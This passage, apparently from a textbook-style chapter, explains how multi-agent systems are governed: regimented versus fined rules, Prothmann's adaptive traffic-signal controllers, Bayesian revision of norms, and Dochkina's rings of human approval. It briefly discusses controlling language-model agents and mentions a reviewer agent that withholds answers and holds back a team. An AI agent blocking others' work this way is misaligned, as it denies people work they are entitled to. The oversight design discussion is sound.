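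An enforced rule leaves this room only if the fine is low enough. In the model that Dell’Anna and colleagues use, each agent has a maximum it will pay to break a rule. In one of their examples, 60% of the agents would pay up to 2, 30% would pay up to 3 and the other 10% would pay nothing. A fine of 2 therefore leaves up to 90% of them with a reason to break the rule, a fine of 3 leaves 30%, and a fine of 4 leaves none. (The paper implies that a fine of 3 would already stop everyone, but by its own definition agents still pay a fine equal to their maximum.)

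Regimentation rules out only the organisations that depend on the forbidden action. Couriers who cannot swap parcels can still get into the habit of following C. A reasonable policy is to regiment the few rules that nobody may break even once, such as a ban on conflicting green lights, and to enforce the others. The constraint hardness that Soulé and colleagues used in training allows settings between regimentation and enforcement.

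Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) write in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* that regimentation is especially difficult in open systems, where agents built by different people come and go. The designer of such a system doesn't know how the agents work inside and so can't fully predict how they will react to a rule. With language-model agents, a designer can regiment a rule by withholding the tool or permission needed to break it. A prompt that only forbids an action doesn't regiment the rule, because the agent can still take the action. The prompt doesn't enforce the rule either, unless somebody monitors the agent and penalises violations.

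### A loop that observes and adjusts

A designer can also add a program that monitors the system and intervenes. Organic computing is a field of research on technical systems that adapt and organise themselves but still pursue goals that people set from outside. Its standard design adds an observer and a controller to a working system. In Prothmann's version for traffic signals, they work as follows:

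1. The observer measures the traffic on each turning, keeps a log and passes a description of the situation to the controller.
2. When traffic changes, the controller selects a signal plan that it has learned to use in such conditions.
3. A separate part of the controller searches for new plans in a traffic simulation and makes the good ones available for use.
4. The controller tracks how each plan performs on the road and updates its estimate of when the plan is suitable.

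The simulation protects drivers, because a program that learned only on the road would have to try a bad plan several times before rejecting it. The loop can also respond to events that no timetable covers, such as the sharp fall in traffic on a main road in Karlsruhe while Germany played England in the World Cup on Sunday 27 June 2010.

Prothmann added a Regional Manager to change which intersections work together, since changing a signal plan does not do this. The Manager coordinates signals so that vehicles can pass several intersections without stopping. Every few minutes, it collects traffic counts, identifies the main streams of traffic and looks for a compatible set of streams whose coordination would benefit many vehicles. It then sends the intersections along those streams an instruction to cooperate. The intersections still work out the timings among themselves, and they can form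 partnerships without the Manager if it breaks down.

### A test with six intersections

Prothmann simulated two rows of three intersections for four hours. In the first half, hourly traffic was 775 vehicles east along each row, 1,035 south through the middle column, and 430 south through each outer column. The main flows reversed in the second half.

Without the Manager, the intersections first coordinated the busiest stream, the middle southbound one. This ruled out coordinating the eastbound streams, so they added the other two southbound ones. The Manager instead chose the two eastbound streams. These carried fewer vehicles in total (1,550 compared with 1,895), but coordination saves stops only after a vehicle's first intersection, and eastbound vehicles then had two more to pass while southbound vehicles had only one. Coordinating the eastbound streams could therefore save up to 3,100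 stops per hour, compared with at most 1,895 for the southbound streams.

The table shows average changes over ten runs, compared with signals that adapted to traffic but did not coordinate.

| Measure | Intersections choose their own partners | Regional Manager chooses partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | −7.6% | −15.7% |
| Fuel consumption | −3.8% | −8.9% |
| Travel time | −2.4% | +0.6% |

The Manager doubled the reduction in stops but did not shorten travel times. Prothmann attributes this to long signal cycles and to the reduced flexibility of coordinated intersections. The graphs omit error bars, so the small differences in travel time may be due to chance. Still, on this evidence, a city that cared mainly about travel times would have little reason to install the Manager.

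The test also showed the effect of delay. When traffic reversed after two hours, stops increased until the intersections had changed partners. A controller that is always late can do worse than no controller. Suppose the delivery team's orders alternate between north and south every hour, and a controller sends most couriers to the side the last hour's orders came from. It will send them to the wrong side every time, so an even split would work better.

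A wrong model can also lead the Manager to coordinate signals for the wrong traffic, because the Manager counts vehicles at each intersection but has no data on their routes. Suppose that 300 vehicles enter a road from the west and 300 from the south, and that 300 go straight on at the next intersection while 300 turn off. The counts are the same whether all the vehicles from the west go straight on or all of them turn off. If they all turn off, a Manager that coordinates the signals for traffic going straight through from the west is serving a stream that doesn't exist, which Prothmann calls a virtual stream. The intersections can work without the Manager, but that doesn't prevent this error, because the Manager is still running and they follow its choice of partners.

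### Learning whether a rule serves its purpose

A similar loop can revise rules. Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, proposed a program that revises rules when enforcing them seems ineffective. Their 2019 version keeps the rule and changes the fine. It records how often agents obey the rule and how often the system meets its objectives, in each context, such as heavy traffic. A Bayesian network, which represents how probabilities depend on one another, combines these records:

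P(success) = P(success | obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(success | broken) × P(broken)

A rule is effective if the probability of success exceeds a target. Suppose this probability is 0.9 when agents obey and 0.5 when they don't, and they obey half the time. The overall probability is then 0.7. To reach 0.8, the system must raise the fine until agents break the rule only a quarter of the time. If success were more likely when agents broke the rule, the system should lower the fine instead. But if the probability were only 0.7 when everyone obeyed and lower when they didn't, no fine could raise it to the target, and the designer would need a different rule.

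Dell'Anna and colleagues tested two ways of choosing a new fine. One moves to the nearest untried fine in the right direction. The other, sensitivity analysis, also estimates how much the rate of violations has to change. They simulated a two-lane ring road with 40 or 100 cars, with or without a stopped car in the way. Each of these four contexts could have one of four fines, giving 256 combinations. Some drivers preferred to go slowly, and others would pay up to 0, 1 or 2 to go fast. The objectives were short trips and few halted cars.

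Averaged over six scenarios, sensitivity analysis found a good combination in 4.98 steps, and the simpler method took 14.73. Three methods that ignored the records averaged 92.39 steps, mostly because one of them was very slow. The fastest of the three took 31.48 steps, about six times as many as sensitivity analysis.

The system sometimes performed best when some cars broke the speed limit. In one scenario, most drivers were cautious and the limit was 3 metres per second. The ten best combinations all required some cars to break the limit in at least three of the four contexts. In light traffic with a stopped car, for example, the violation rate had to be between 9% and 17%. Regimenting the limit, so that no car could break it, would have ruled out all ten combinations.

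The method requires knowing how much each type of driver will pay. It also learns correlations, which can make its estimates wrong. For example, if drivers speed mainly on empty roads, speeding will seem to shorten trips more than it does, unless the network accounts for traffic density, as this one did.

The 2022 method by Dell'Anna and colleagues uses recorded trips that a person or program has labelled good or bad, and needs no information about what agents want. Each rule has a condition, a ban and a deadline. For example, a vehicle that enters the second kilometre of a motorway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. The method generates variants of a rule and keeps the one that best separates good trips from bad ones.

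The researchers tested the revision method on 100 sets of 1,500 simulated trips, each recorded under a randomly chosen speed rule. A trip was good if it was fast enough and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below a limit. Revision raised the share of trips that the rules classified correctly from 54% to 78%. However, about 52.5% of the trips were good, so a rule that banned nothing would have done almost as well as the original rules. On new trips recorded with no rule in force, accuracy rose only from 50% to 59%. These figures measure how well a rule fits past behaviour, not whether traffic improves once the rule applies.

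An overly strict rule can also hide the evidence against it. If a very low speed limit causes a traffic jam, the records may show only drivers who obeyed the limit and had bad trips. The method can then only make the limit stricter, when the designer should relax it. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest collecting data under different rules, or under none. This is another argument against regimenting a rule whose value is uncertain, since agents then cannot break it and nobody can observe what would happen if they did.

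### Which changes need a person's approval

A system that can revise its own rules might revise the ones its designer wanted to keep. Dochkina proposes sorting the parts of an organisation into three rings by who may change them. The last column shows how this applies to the delivery team.

| Ring | Contents | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Mission, values and the right to abstain | People only | Couriers must deliver parcels safely |
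| Standards | Metrics, governance and audit | The system proposes and people approve | How the team measures lateness |
| Protocols | Coordination parameters, batch sizes and thresholds | The system alone, using A/B tests | How many parcels a courier loads at once |

An A/B test compares two versions of something in use. The rings are based on the principle that people should keep more control over why the organisation acts than over how.

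Dochkina describes the framework as a theoretical model and has not tested it. The pilot study Dochkina cites in support did not involve people approving changes.

The outermost ring may give the system too much control, because a technical setting can change who has authority. A reviewer that withholds answers can hold back a whole team, as in the experiment by Yang, Thakur and colleagues, yet its threshold for withholding them would seem to belong in this ring. It would be safer to require human approval for any change that affects which agents can direct, block or replace others, even if it alters only one number. A/B tests also try new arrangements on real work, whereas Prothmann's controller first tries new signal plans in simulation.

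### Recording, reversing and answering for a change

A person approving a change needs to know what will be different, what evidence supports the change and what result would count as failure. A log of edits, like the one the historian keeps in Hübner and colleagues' reorganisation group, covers only changes to the written plan. It would miss D and E starting to follow C, because nobody edits the plan when that happens. The log must therefore also record behaviour, such as who contacts whom and whose route each courier takes.

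Reversing a change takes more than restoring the old specification. Suppose the delivery team tries the market for a week and then goes back to a dispatcher. The couriers may still hold parcels they won by bidding, and they may have learned to favour short detours over urgent deliveries. The designer must decide who delivers those parcels and restore the couriers' earlier policies, or their stored notes if they are language-model agents. These steps do not undo deliveries already made to the wrong house. It is therefore safer to try the market in one district first.

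Dochkina's rings assign decisions but not responsibility for the results. A natural extension would make whoever approves a change answerable for it, and whoever sets the limits of the outermost ring answerable for what the system does within them. Open systems complicate this because, as Dell'Anna and colleagues describe them, one person may design the system and others the agents. If another company's courier learns to profit by breaking rules and paying small fines, responsibility may lie with the designer who set the fines, the one who built the courier, or both. The two designers should agree in advance who may suspend the courier and who pays for any losses.

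### What the limits cost

When a limit prevents useful adaptation, the loss is easy to overlook because it is not recorded. For example, a regimented ban might prevent swaps that would save ten minutes on every busy day.

Automatic supervision can run on modest hardware. Prothmann estimates that a standard PC could run the Regional Manager for several dozen intersections, and delays of a few seconds in sending data don't matter. Human approval is much slower. If a team proposes 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing them takes ten hours a day. Reviewers will either fall behind or approve changes without studying them properly, so designers should require human approval only for changes that affect authority or are hard to reverse.

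Approval also slows the system's response. Parunak and Brueckner, in Weyns and Müller's collection, point out that a system may react too slowly if it has to consult several layers of a hierarchy. Purely local decisions avoid this delay, but they limit how far ahead the system can look, and they work well enough only while the near future resembles the recent past.

Rules can also outlast the roles they mention. Suppose the dispatcher must approve every parcel over 20 kilograms, and the team adopts a market without a dispatcher. If the software makes the rule impossible to break, no heavy parcel can leave the depot. If the only enforcement is a fine on the dispatcher, there is nobody to fine and heavy parcels leave unchecked. The designer can avoid both problems by writing the rule about an action, so that no courier may load a heavy parcel until another agent has checked it. The motorway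 rules already have this form, since they refer to a vehicle's type, position and speed.

A rule about results, such as "no parcel may injure a courier", would remain valid through even more reorganisations, but it is harder to apply to a single agent. Dell'Anna and colleagues explain that a traffic system can't simply prohibit collisions, because a driver's chance of avoiding one also depends on other drivers and the weather.
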